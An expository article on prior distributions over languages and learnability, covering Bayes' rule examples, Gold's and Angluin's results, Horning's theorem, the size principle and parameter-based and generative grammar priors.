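# Prior distributions over languages and the learnability of human language

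## What is a prior over languages, and why does a learner need one?

A prior over languages is a probability distribution that represents how plausible a learner finds each possible language before hearing any of its sentences. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists use priors to describe how a child or a computer program learns a whole language from a limited sample of sentences. The idea combines the mathematical study of grammar, which the linguist Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, with Bayesian statistics, a theory of how to revise degrees of belief as evidence comes in.

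Children in one community hear different sentences and still end up with the same adult grammar, even though many other generalisations would fit what each of them heard. Pearl and Goldwater, in *Statistical Learning, Inductive Bias, and Bayesian Inference in Language Acquisition*, infer from this that children favour some generalisations over others. Researchers have long disagreed about what this bias consists of. Nativists think it is detailed and specific to language, while empiricists think general limits on memory and processing are enough to explain it. Either side can state its position exactly as a prior, then work out what a learner with that prior would conclude from a given body of speech.

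### Why the sentences alone cannot settle it

Suppose a child has heard ten thousand different English sentences. One language that fits them contains only those sentences. Another is English as adults know it. A third is English without any sentence of exactly 41 words, provided that none of the ten thousand was that long. Because sentences have no maximum length, there are infinitely many unheard strings, and each way of admitting some and excluding others gives another language that fits. Another thousand sentences would eliminate many of these languages but leave infinitely many. Requiring the language to have a finite grammar, which is a finite list of rules that generates its sentences, also rules out many languages, because there are more sets of strings than finite lists of rules. Infinitely many would still remain.

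The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the general problem, which is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses make contradictory predictions about the first emerald examined after t. It is easy to invent endlessly many such predicates, and grue-like grammars too. For instance, a grammar might put the verb before the object until a child's third birthday and the object before the verb from then on. Nothing the child hears before that birthday counts against this grammar.

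Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a predicate needs a date depends on which words are taken as basic. If the basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), then "green" has to be defined with a date. He concluded that no formal test separates good predicates from bad ones, and proposed that people project "green" because they have projected it so often before, which he called entrenchment. That may describe adults well enough, but an infant starting on a first language has no such record, so something else must determine which predicates it projects.

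The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, due mainly to David Wolpert, establish a related point by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting from the mornings before. Each rule is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three, and never in one. Averaged over the eight histories, no rule beats guessing. A rule that does well in some histories must do badly in others, so any procedure that goes from data alone to a conclusion has an inductive bias. The usual definition of bias, which Gordon and desJardins take from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the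 examples.

These theorems weight every history equally, which assumes that the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that learning is impossible by assumption in such a world. The theorems therefore do not show, as people often suppose, that all learners are equally good in the world as it is. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever recommended the equal weighting. He argues that a learner does well only to the extent that its bias matches the problems it meets, and that nobody can work out which bias to adopt merely by observing that the world is orderly.

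The no-free-lunch theorems also don't imply that each subject needs its own bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and that neural networks designed for images also generalise on tables of data, such as records of airline delays. One broad preference for simple patterns can apparently help with many kinds of data. For language, the theorems therefore guarantee that a child has some bias, but they don't determine anything else about it.

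### Languages, grammars and Bayes' rule

In the mathematical tradition, a language is any set of strings, where a string is a finite sequence of symbols or words. *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?* lists the simplifications Chomsky made to treat human languages this way: a language has infinitely many sentences, whether a string is grammatical does not depend on its meaning, and the line between grammatical and ungrammatical is sharp. All of these are debatable, but they make it possible to sort languages by the kind of machine that could recognise their sentences.

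Recognizing a regular language takes only a fixed amount of memory. One example is the set of strings made up of any number of a's, including none. *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) compares this set to the way English can put many adjectives in a row, as in "the adorable, friendly, young monkey". A machine checking such a string doesn't need to remember anything from one adjective to the next.

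Recognising a context-free language can require memory with no fixed limit, organised as a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A machine can recognise it by adding a marker to the stack for every a and removing one for every b. Nested clauses in English have a similar structure, as in "the rat the cat chased escaped", where two nouns come before their two verbs.

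A machine with a single stack cannot recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Once it has matched the b's against the a's, the stack is empty and it has nothing to check the c's against. This language is context-sensitive, and the machines for that class can move back and forth over a working space the length of the input.

Each of these classes contains the one before it. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) places English beyond the regular languages, and some phenomena in natural languages are beyond the context-free ones too. Linguists have since added a "mildly context-sensitive" class just above context-free. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* notes that this class supposedly includes every natural language.

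A language can also be defined as a probability distribution over strings, which specifies how often each sentence occurs as well as whether it is allowed. Johnson (2013), in *Language Acquisition as Statistical Inference*, gives a toy grammar in which every rule has a probability. A sentence has a subject with probability 0.8; a verb phrase puts the verb before its object with probability 0.9 and after it with probability 0.1; the noun is "cats" or "dogs" with probability 0.5 each; the verb is "chase" with probability 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities of the rules used in "cats chase dogs" gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.072, and the same calculation for "cats dogs chase" gives 0.008. Both strings belong to the language as a set, but a learner who hears a few dozen sentences will probably hear the first and may never hear the second. Johnson doubts that such probabilities are part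 of what speakers know about their language. Learners might use them to find the rules and then ignore them.

The languages or grammars that a learner is able to consider make up its hypothesis space. Write h for one of these hypotheses and d for the sentences heard. The prior P(h) is the probability the learner gives to h before hearing d. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of hearing those sentences if h is correct. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior P(h | d), the probability of h after the sentences have come in:

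P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The denominator P(d) is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of likelihood times prior. It only makes the posteriors add up to one, so a learner can compare two hypotheses by just multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood.

Take a learner who is considering two grammars. Under the verb-object grammar, 90 per cent of sentences have the verb before the object. Under the object-verb grammar only 30 per cent do, because speakers now and then move an object to the end. The learner hears three sentences, all with the verb first, and treats them as independent. Their likelihood is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the verb-object grammar and 0.3³ = 0.027 under the object-verb grammar, a ratio of 27 to 1. If the learner began with even priors, the posterior of the verb-object grammar is

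(0.5 × 0.729) / (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.027) ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose the learner began out strongly expecting the object-verb grammar and gave its rival a prior of only 0.05. The same three sentences yield

(0.05 × 0.729) / (0.05 × 0.729 + 0.95 × 0.027) ≈ 0.59.

One learner is nearly certain and the other is only a little better than undecided, on identical evidence. The gap does not last. Three more verb-object sentences take the sceptical learner to about 0.97. A sentence with the object first would have pushed the other way, since it has probability 0.1 under one grammar and 0.7 under the other; had the even-handed learner heard one after the first three, its 0.96 would have dropped to 0.79. (When one candidate language lies wholly inside another, the same arithmetic can favour the smaller one, an effect that goes by the name of the size principle.)

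### Hard and soft, innate and learned, general and specific

If the learner in the example had given the verb-object grammar a prior of exactly zero, no number of sentences would have led it to that grammar, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Pearl and Goldwater call this exclusion from the hypothesis space a hard constraint. A low prior is a soft constraint, which means the learner needs more evidence to acquire the grammar. For example, a learner confined to regular languages can at best memorise the pattern aⁿbⁿ up to some fixed length, while a learner that gives context-free grammars a low prior will learn the full pattern with enough examples.

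Soft constraints can be quite indirect. Johnson gave a learning program five sentences like "the dog bites a cat" and a grammar that left nearly everything open, including which words were nouns, verbs or determiners (words like "the" and "a") and whether determiners came before or after nouns. Without a prior, the program looked only for the rule probabilities that made the sentences most likely. It worked out where the verbs went but not how the noun phrases were structured, because "the dog" could be a determiner followed by a noun or a noun followed by a determiner. Tiny random differences in the starting values determined which analysis it chose. Johnson then added a prior that favoured having few determiners, without specifying any word or order. The program now put determiners first, because that analysis needs only two of them, "the" and "a".

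A learner's bias can also come from sources other than its prior, such as the choice of what to assign probabilities to. Johnson's program gave a high probability to "a bone bites a dog", which it had never encountered, because it had learned probabilities for rules, and rules can recombine. If he had assigned a probability to each complete sentence structure instead, the same procedure would have put all its probability on the five sentences, leaving none for new ones.

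A prior is what a learner expects before seeing a particular set of data, and it need not be innate. Johnson compares it to Universal Grammar, Chomsky's term for the knowledge of language that every child brings to the task, because both are what the learner has in the absence of data. That comparison is fair for a newborn. After that, the posterior from one batch of sentences becomes the prior for the next, so the 0.96 above is the learner's prior probability when the fourth sentence arrives. Pearl and Goldwater describe a learner who notices that verbs come before their objects and that words like "could" come before main verbs, and who concludes that phrases in this language generally begin with their main word. This learner will expect "on icebergs" rather than "icebergs on" before ever hearing a preposition with a noun. That expectation is a prior about prepositions, and it came entirely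 from experience. A strong prior in a four-year-old therefore doesn't prove that the child was born with it, and showing where it came from takes separate evidence.

A bias can be specific to language or more general, and either kind might be innate or learned. A preference for short rules could apply to tunes or tile patterns as well as grammars, while a preference for determiners before nouns applies only to language. Pearl and Goldwater review an experiment in which infants picked out recurring groups of musical tones using the same statistics that they use to find words in a stream of syllables, which suggests that this ability is not specific to language. Another experiment in their review compared infants of seven and nine months. The younger ones relied on how often one syllable follows another to find words, and the older ones relied more on stress. Stress patterns differ between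 languages, so the nine-month-olds had very probably learned this language-specific bias from the language around them. Bayes' rule works the same way for grammars as for coin tosses, so Pearl and Goldwater place anything language-specific in the hypothesis space, where a modeller has to spell it out.

### What an ideal learner can explain

Bayesian models of language learning describe what an ideal learner, one who extracts everything relevant from the input, should conclude given a certain hypothesis space, prior and body of speech. They do not imply that infants multiply likelihoods by priors. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between explaining what problem a system solves and why its answer is right, and explaining the steps by which it reaches that answer. Bayesian models give the first kind of explanation. Most of the programs that compute the ideal learner's conclusion process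 the whole body of speech at once, while a child has to deal with each sentence as it comes and cannot go back to it later.

Some researchers find this idealisation unsatisfying, as Pearl and Goldwater acknowledge, and a newer line of work tries to approximate the ideal answer by more realistic means. The idealisation is still useful. If an ideal learner acquires a rule from the speech that children hear, then that speech and the stated biases are enough to learn the rule, which undermines the claim that some further innate constraint is indispensable. Children may learn the rule differently, so researchers have to test the model's predictions against children's actual behaviour.

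Johnson reports that when researchers moved from toy examples to corpora of millions of words, looking for the grammar that made the sentences most likely gave very unnatural phrase structures, often worse than assuming that every sentence branches to the right. For these grammars and these strings, the most likely answer is a bad one, even when the search works. When researchers start the program from rules and probabilities taken from sentences that linguists had analysed by hand, the likelihood goes up but the accuracy of the analyses drops sharply. Johnson suggests that either the grammars are of the wrong kind or children use information beyond the strings of words, such as what the speaker means or is looking at. By the time he wrote, adding a suitable prior had brought improvements that he calls "significant but not ground-breaking".

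## Can a language be learned from correct examples alone?

Chater and Vitányi's *'Ideal learning' of natural language* reports wide agreement that children are told little or nothing about which strings of words are ungrammatical, and seem unwilling to use what they are told. Children therefore have to rely on positive evidence, which consists only of sentences of the language. In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold asked what any learner could achieve with such evidence alone. His answer was so discouraging that many cognitive scientists took it to show that children must be born with some knowledge of language. The answer changes a good deal if the learner can assume that sentences arrive as random samples.

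### Gold's theorem

In Gold's setting, an imaginary opponent picks a target language from a given class. The opponent then presents only sentences from that language, one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. Gold called such a sequence a text. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses are right from some finite point on. Nobody tells the learner when it has reached that point, and it may be unable to tell, because a later sentence could refute its guess. A class is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

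Some classes of languages can be learned from correct examples alone. If every language in the class is finite, the learner can guess the set of sentences heard so far, which will be right once every sentence has appeared. Gold also proved that any class containing only finitely many languages is identifiable. According to Clark's *Learnability*, linguists have used this result to justify theories that allow only a finite number of human grammars.

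No learner can identify every language in the class made up of all finite languages and one infinite language, {a, aa, aaa, …}. Suppose a learner identifies every finite language. The opponent repeats "a" until the learner guesses {a}, which it must eventually do because "a" repeated forever is a text for {a}. The opponent then repeats "aa" until the learner guesses {a, aa}, which it must do for the same reason, then moves on to "aaa", and so on without end. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so the whole sequence is a text for that language. But the learner guesses a finite language infinitely many times, so it never settles on the infinite one.

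A learner could avoid this by guessing the infinite language at some point and never changing its guess. The opponent would then repeat the sentences already given, so the target would be a finite language and the learner's guess would stay wrong. The same argument works for any infinite language, because the opponent can introduce its sentences one by one. Therefore, no learner can identify a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. Such classes include the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages. The proof holds however much memory or computing power the learner has.

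The argument also works without finite languages. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, treat integers as sentences and consider a class that contains the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one. The opponent withholds one integer until the learner guesses the set without it, then presents that integer and withholds another. In the end every integer has appeared, yet the learner has kept guessing that one was missing. A learner allowed two guesses at a time can identify this class. It puts the integers in a fixed order and always guesses both the full set and the set that leaves out only the first integer yet to appear. Charikar and colleagues prove that a class is identifiable with k guesses exactly when it is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with one guess.

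### Angluin's condition and the subset problem

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a class of languages is identifiable exactly when every language L in it has a "tell-tale". This is a finite set T of sentences from L such that no other language in the class both contains all of T and is contained in L. In symbols, no language L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

A learner can use tell-tales by going through the languages in a fixed order and guessing the first one that contains every sentence heard so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The target will eventually pass both tests. An earlier language that lacks some sentence of the target will fail once that sentence appears. An earlier language that contains the target and more will never pass, because part of its tell-tale lies outside the target. Otherwise the target would be a smaller language containing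 that tell-tale, which the condition forbids. The learner therefore settles on the target after finitely many sentences. If some language has no tell-tale, every finite sample of it also fits some smaller language in the class, and the opponent can use these smaller languages as in Gold's proof. A computable learner also needs a procedure for finding the tell-tales.

A finite language can serve as its own tell-tale, but {a, aa, aaa, …} has none if every finite language is in the class. Angluin had already found that the pattern languages, an infinite class of mostly infinite languages, are identifiable, as *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) recounts. The pattern xbx, for instance, generates "aba", "abbab" and every other string made by replacing both x's with the same non-empty string. A pattern is never longer than the strings it generates, so only finitely many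 patterns fit any given string. A pattern language therefore has a tell-tale made up of one of its strings and, for each smaller pattern language containing that string, another of its strings that the smaller language lacks.

The tell-tale guards against guessing a language that contains the whole target and more. A learner that guesses too small a language will eventually hear a sentence that refutes the guess, but if the guess contains the target and more, every sentence it hears will fit, and it will never have a reason to retreat. Linguists call this the subset problem. A child who hears "she told the story to me", "she told me the story" and "she explained the story to me" might conclude that "she explained me the story" is also English. Nothing that competent speakers say will contradict this conclusion, yet English speakers end up rejecting the sentence.

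The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004) describes how nativists argue from this point. Without negative information, something else must keep the child from choosing too large a language. The most plausible candidate is a mental ability that seems to be specific to language and unlearned, and so must be innate. One proposal is the subset principle, under which the child always chooses the smallest language compatible with the evidence. This works for a suitably restricted class of languages. But if the child can consider the language that consists only of the sentences heard so far, that language is always the smallest, and the child will never generalise.

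### Random samples and the size principle

Gold's opponent can delay any sentence for as long as it likes, so the learner can't infer anything from a sentence's absence. Suppose instead that each sentence is an independent random draw from the target language. Consider two languages, one with 10 sentences and one with 100, where the larger contains the smaller and all the sentences of a language are equally likely. The learner gives the smaller language a prior of only 0.1. After n sentences, all of them in the smaller language, its posterior is

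0.1 × (1/10)ⁿ / (0.1 × (1/10)ⁿ + 0.9 × (1/100)ⁿ).

Suppose a language of ten sentences is contained in a language of a hundred, and a learner hears sentences drawn uniformly at random from the correct one. If the learner gives the smaller language a prior probability of 0.1, hearing one of its ten sentences raises that probability to 0.53, two to 0.92 and three to 0.99. Both languages allow everything the learner has heard, but the smaller one spreads its probability over fewer sentences, so each example multiplies the odds in its favor by ten, an effect called the size principle. If the larger language were correct, the chance that three draws would all come from those ten sentences would be one in a thousand. A single sentence from the other ninety would permanently reduce the smaller language's probability to zero.

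The learner has concluded, without being told, that ninety strings are probably ungrammatical. Chomsky called this kind of information indirect negative evidence. It makes the subset problem less severe, because a guess that is too large loses probability with each sentence, even though no sentence refutes it.

How much the learner can conclude depends on how it thinks the sentences were chosen. Suppose someone picks strings from the hundred without regard to the target language and then says which are grammatical. If the first three are all grammatical and belong to both languages, their likelihood is the same under either language, so the probability of the smaller language stays at 0.1. Psychologists call this weak sampling, and they call drawing sentences from the target language itself strong sampling. A learner can also be wrong to assume strong sampling. If adults who speak the hundred-sentence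 language use only the ten easiest sentences with infants, an infant who treats these as random draws will be 99 per cent sure of the wrong language after three sentences. This mistake is easy to correct, because the first harder sentence the infant hears rules that language out.

The sentences of an infinite language can't all be equally likely, but the same reasoning applies. In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, the computer scientist James Horning (1969) worked through an example with ten strings, each containing an even number of a's: b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaa, aabb and bbaba. One grammar generates every string of a's and b's. It produces each letter with one of four equally likely rules, so the sample's 32 letters have a likelihood of (1/4)³². Another grammar generates only strings with an even number of a's. It produces each letter with one of three equally likely rules,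 so the sample has a higher likelihood, (1/3)³².

Horning's prior favoured the looser grammar by 256 to 1 because that grammar is simpler to write down. The likelihood favours the tighter grammar by (4/3)³², or nearly 10,000 to 1, so the tighter grammar is about 39 times as probable overall. (Horning used rounded logarithms and got 44.) With a sample of only 19 letters, the looser grammar would still have been more probable.

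### Horning's theorem

Horning then proved that a Bayesian learner of this kind will succeed with any target on its list, under the following assumptions. The list consists of unambiguous context-free grammars with probabilities attached to their rules. Each grammar has a known, computable prior above zero, and the list is ordered roughly from most to least probable. The learner sees sentences drawn independently from one of these grammars.

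The list may be infinite, so the learner cannot compare every posterior. Horning's procedure first finds the earliest grammar that could have generated all the sentences so far and multiplies its prior by its likelihood to get a number δ. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so any grammar with a prior below δ must have a lower posterior than this one. That leaves finitely many grammars, and the learner guesses the one with the highest posterior. Horning proved that for any ε above zero, there is some number of sentences after which the learner's chance of guessing anything but the best grammar stays below ε. If several grammars generate the same sentences with the same probabilities, no data could distinguish them, and "best" means the one with the highest prior.

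The proof divides the target's rivals into two groups. Those far down the list have so little prior probability between them that they contribute at most ε/2 to the chance of error. This leaves a finite number of more probable rivals. For each rival G′ of the target G, Horning takes the sum over all sentences x

R = Σ √(P(x | G) × P(x | G′)),

which is less than 1 whenever the two grammars assign different probabilities. The chance that G′ is still competitive after k sentences is at most a constant times Rᵏ, so it shrinks towards zero. For the languages of 10 and 100 sentences, R is 10 × √(1/10 × 1/100), or about 0.32, so the bound falls by roughly two-thirds with every sentence.

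This doesn't contradict Gold's result, because the misleading texts in his proof still exist but random draws have almost no chance of producing them. Horning also showed that the prior hardly matters in the long run, since a mistaken prior only delays learning if it gives the right grammar some probability.

The delay could be enormous, though. Horning estimated that several hundred to a few thousand grammars of the simplest type are no more complex than the one for even numbers of a's, and that only about twenty of those fit the ten strings. For a grammar two or three times as complex, the procedure would have to consider millions or billions of grammars. Horning called for other methods to discard unsuitable grammars before the Bayesian comparison begins.

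### What the learner must know about the sampling

Horning's learner knows which sentences each grammar allows and how often each sentence should occur. In a 1988 technical report, Angluin examined how far a learner can do without knowing these frequencies.

Her positive result still requires a lot of the learner, which must have a list of probability distributions over sentences and an algorithm that computes any of them as accurately as it wishes. If the sentences are independent draws from a distribution on the list, the learner can identify that distribution with probability one. Vitányi and Chater (2012) point out in *Identification of Probabilities of Languages* that such a list can't contain every computable distribution, because no algorithm can list them all. They represented sentences as whole numbers and extended the result to every computable distribution with a finite mean, for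 a learner that calculates with a known rounding error.

Angluin also considered a learner that knows only that every sentence of the target has some chance of occurring and that no other string does. Random sampling gives this learner no advantage, and it can identify exactly the same classes as in Gold's setting. An awkward distribution can have the same effect as the opponent. Suppose that speakers of the hundred-sentence language use the extra ninety sentences only once in a million times. After a thousand sentences the learner will probably have heard only the other ten, and if it knows nothing about frequencies it can't tell whether the rest are ungrammatical or just rare. If it had only two finite languages to choose between, it could find the right one by waiting long enough. But in a class like Gold's there is always a larger finite language that fits, and some distribution under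 which the difference takes longer to appear.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for any class of languages that meets Angluin's 1980 condition, some learner's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of sentences. The exponential rate depends on the distribution the sentences are drawn from, so no fixed number of sentences is enough in all cases. For any other class, no learner's chance of error goes to zero under every distribution.

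Less detailed knowledge of the sampling may be enough. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* describes a method for any listed family of languages for which a program can decide whether a given string belongs to a given language. The learner must be able to calculate the minimum probability each string would have if it belonged to the language. Suppose that "she explained me the story", if grammatical, would make up at least one sentence in a thousand. The chance of never hearing it in 5,000 independent sentences would be at most 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so its absence would be strong evidence that it is ungrammatical. Any particular sentence is in fact far rarer than that, so a child would have to look for missing types of sentence, such as "explain" followed by a person and then a thing.

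A learner that only has to be approximately right still needs assumptions about how its examples are distributed. Clark and Thollard (2004), in *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples*, note that even regular languages are not learnable by the usual approximate standard if the examples can follow any distribution. They therefore consider only distributions generated by probabilistic finite-state machines, and present a learning algorithm for that case.

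### What computable Bayesian learners lose

Horning's procedure follows Bayes' rule, and a computer can run it. In *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988) proved that computable learners can solve some problems only by not following Bayes' rule. They constructed one such problem. A computable learner can follow Bayes' rule on this problem, but it will then fail to solve it. A Bayesian learner can solve it, but only by doing things that no computer program could do.

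Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives a related example of how this can happen. Number all computer programs, and call a sequence of 0s and 1s self-describing if the count of 0s before its first 1 is the number of a program that computes the whole sequence. One learner predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, then runs the program with that number to predict the rest. It makes just one mistake. Another learner has a computable list of complete sequences and predicts from the earliest one that fits the data so far. No such list contains every self-describing sequence, because some programs stop producing output partway through and no algorithm can filter out all of them. The first learner avoids this problem because it only has to run the one program identified by the data.

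Belot explains that when the task is to name a program that computes the sequence, Bayesian learning amounts to searching a list in this way and has the same limits. When the task is only to predict the next digit, a computable Bayesian can succeed wherever any computable learner can, but in doing so it can't, in general, become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees, or use a prior that includes all its relevant background knowledge.

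Horning avoided these difficulties by assuming that a program can compute the probability each grammar assigns to each sentence. The loss is therefore a problem for learners that consider almost any program as a hypothesis, but probably less of a problem for learners restricted to the kinds of grammar that linguists propose.

### Does Gold's worst case apply to children?

In Gold's model, an opponent chooses each sentence in response to the learner's guesses. Parents can't see which grammar a child currently favours, and they aren't trying to prolong the child's mistakes. Clark regards the standard Gold model as misleading because it demands success even when someone chooses examples to deceive the learner.

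Restricting the opponent can make more languages learnable even if sentences aren't chosen at random. Gold proved that a learner can identify any language whose sentences a program can list, provided the text itself comes from a simple kind of program that always finishes because it fixes the length of each loop in advance. The learner searches for a program that produces the exact sequence it has heard. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, argues that researchers have largely overlooked how much depends on whether texts must be computable. Parents don't recite sentences from a fixed program, so this is hardly a model of how children learn, but it weakens the case for treating Gold's theorem as a general result about learning from correct examples alone.

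The sentences children hear aren't independent random draws either. A question makes certain answers likely, people repeat themselves, and adults tend to speak to small children in short sentences about whatever is nearby. Horning called independence the "really strong condition" in his theorem and doubted that it held in every application. He noted, however, that the proof can tolerate some dependence, because it needs only the relative frequencies of sentences to converge properly over time. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) likewise extends identification with probability one to certain Markov chains, in which each item depends on the one before.

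A systematic gap between what is grammatical and what adults say to children is harder to deal with. English allows sentences of 200 words, and a child who concluded that they were ungrammatical because she never heard one would be wrong. To learn from the absence of a sentence, the child needs some idea of whether people would have said it if the grammar allowed it. Learning grammatical rules instead of a list of sentences provides part of this, because a rule that allows long sentences also applies to short ones. Slips of the tongue are also a problem, because Horning's basic procedure discards any grammar that can't generate a sentence in its input. One mistake by a parent would therefore eliminate the right grammar unless the model allowed for errors.

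Even where Gold's theorem applies, children may be able to consider many grammars, because the theorem limits only the range of languages a learner can acquire. Clark distinguishes this range from the learner's hypothesis space. A child might be able to represent a version of English with no sentences of exactly 41 words, yet always choose ordinary English. That child would fail to learn the stranger language if it were the target, even though it was in the hypothesis space. A low prior can therefore limit what a learner acquires, just as outright exclusion can. The theorem also doesn't imply that the learner's bias is specific to language. Ray Solomonoff, and later Chater and Vitányi, proved that a general preference for simplicity is enough for certain kinds of learning from positive evidence.

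Some linguists are uneasy about how the probabilistic results define success. Clark and Lappin (2009) explain that a model can approximate the distribution of sentences without distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and that many linguists take speakers' judgements of grammaticality as their main evidence. This objection applies to approximate learning. It doesn't apply in the same way to Horning's learner, which converges on a grammar that determines which strings belong to the language.

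Gold's criterion may be too strict, because it requires the learner to identify the whole language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner given only positive evidence can reach a point after which it produces only new, correct sentences of the target, even if the order of the examples is as unhelpful as in Gold's setting. The learner does this by becoming more cautious, so it may never use much of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that for most classes of languages, a large family of generators cannot both avoid errors and cover the whole language unless the learner also receives examples of strings outside it. An overcautious child could therefore always speak correctly and still not know English, because adults also understand and accept kinds of sentences that they rarely say.

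Most of these theorems also describe what happens eventually, with no limit on the number of sentences. Chater and Vitányi stress that this is true of their own work, and note that arguments against learnability usually ignore speed as well. A learner with unlimited time can succeed with almost any prior that doesn't exclude the target language, but a child has only a few years, so a prior that slows learning could still prevent the child from learning English.

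## How is a prior over languages written down?

A learner with infinitely many candidate languages needs a formula or procedure that gives a probability for any candidate, because it can't store a separate probability for each one. Most such procedures assign probabilities to grammars, so a language's prior is the sum of the priors of the grammars that generate it.

### Grammars set by parameters

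In the 1980s Chomsky proposed that human languages share one set of principles and differ in the values of a limited number of parameters. One parameter might determine whether verbs come before or after their objects, and another whether a sentence can leave out its subject. Thirteen parameters with two values each allow at most 2¹³ = 8,192 grammars, and a uniform prior gives each one a probability of 1/8,192. A prior can also favour one value of each parameter. If every favoured value has probability 0.9, independently of the others, the grammar with all thirteen favoured values has a prior probability of 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. Each parameter switched to its unfavoured value divides this probability by nine.

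The probabilities attached to grammar rules vary continuously, so a prior over them has to be a density. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. If a category has m possible rules with probabilities θ₁ to θₘ, the density is proportional to

θ₁^(α−1) × θ₂^(α−1) × … × θₘ^(α−1).

When α is 1, every combination of probabilities is equally likely. When α is below 1, the density is highest where most of the probabilities are close to zero. Johnson used a sparse prior like this to express the preference for few determiners.

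A learner can also choose among parameter settings without using Bayes' rule. In *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition* (2018), the linguist Charles Yang describes a "variational" learner. For each sentence, it picks grammar A with probability p or grammar B with probability q = 1 − p, and tries to analyse the sentence with that grammar. If it picks A and the analysis succeeds, p rises to p + γq, where γ is the learning rate. If the analysis fails, p falls to (1 − γ)p. The same rule applies to q when the learner picks B. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, a success with A raises p to 0.55 and a failure lowers it to 0.45.

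Yang uses this model to explain why English-speaking children under three leave out as many as 30 per cent of their subjects. He suggests they sometimes use a grammar like that of Chinese, in which speakers can drop a subject that is already the topic of conversation. Such a grammar allows questions like "where go?" but not "what see?", in which the object has moved to the front. In recorded speech, a boy named Adam followed this pattern closely. Of his 120 "wh-" questions with a missing subject, 114 were of the "where go?" type, while 209 of his 215 questions about an object included the subject. These counts come from one child, but they are fairly specific evidence about which grammars children consider.

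The Chinese-type grammar fails on sentences like "there is a car coming", whose subject refers to nothing. These make up about 1 per cent of what adults say to children. If the English grammar always succeeds and the Chinese-type grammar fails 1 per cent of the time, the probability of the Chinese-type grammar shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 0.01γ per sentence. With γ = 0.01, it halves after about 7,000 sentences. A Bayesian learner that treated such sentences as impossible under the Chinese-type grammar would reject that grammar after hearing one. Children's omissions decline gradually, which fits Yang's model, but a Bayesian learner that allowed for errors would also change gradually.

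The variational learner's updates depend only on whether a grammar can analyse a sentence, not on how probable the grammar makes it, so the learner can't benefit from the size principle. If every sentence of A also belonged to B, neither grammar would ever fail, and p would fluctuate with no tendency to rise.

Yang reports that the learner reliably finds the target in a test with thirteen word-order parameters. Someone still has to specify the parameters, and he acknowledges that linguists are reconsidering whether such parameters exist. His update rule doesn't depend on them, because it works for any finite set of hypotheses, including hypotheses the child has constructed from experience.

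### A grammar that generates grammars

A prior can cover an unlimited range of grammars if it describes how to build one by a series of random choices. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, used such a prior to ask whether a learner could discover phrase structure from speech to a child. Their procedure starts by choosing a type of grammar T, with all types equally likely. It then chooses the number of categories n, such as noun phrase and verb phrase. For each category k it chooses a number of rules Rₖ and a set of rule probabilities θₖ. For each rule i it chooses how many symbols Nᵢ to put on the right-hand side, and draws each symbol at random from the V symbols available. The prior of a grammar G is the product of the probabilities of all these choices:

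P(G | T) = P(n) × ∏ₖ [ P(Rₖ) × P(θₖ) × ∏ᵢ ( P(Nᵢ) × (1/V)^Nᵢ ) ]

Each count follows a geometric distribution, in which 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, 3 has probability 1/8, and so on.

For example, the grammar S → aSb | ab generates aⁿbⁿ. The vertical bar separates its two rules. S becomes either aSb, which contains another S to replace, or ab, which ends the process. The prior gives probability 1/2 to having one category and 1/4 to having two rules. The rules' lengths, three symbols and two, have probabilities 1/8 and 1/4. Each of these five symbols is S, a or b, with probability 1/3 each, which contributes (1/3)⁵. Leaving aside the rule probabilities, on which the prior is uniform, the product is 1/62,208. Adding a third rule, S → ba, would divide this by 72: by 2 for having another rule, by 4 for its length and by 9 for its two symbols.

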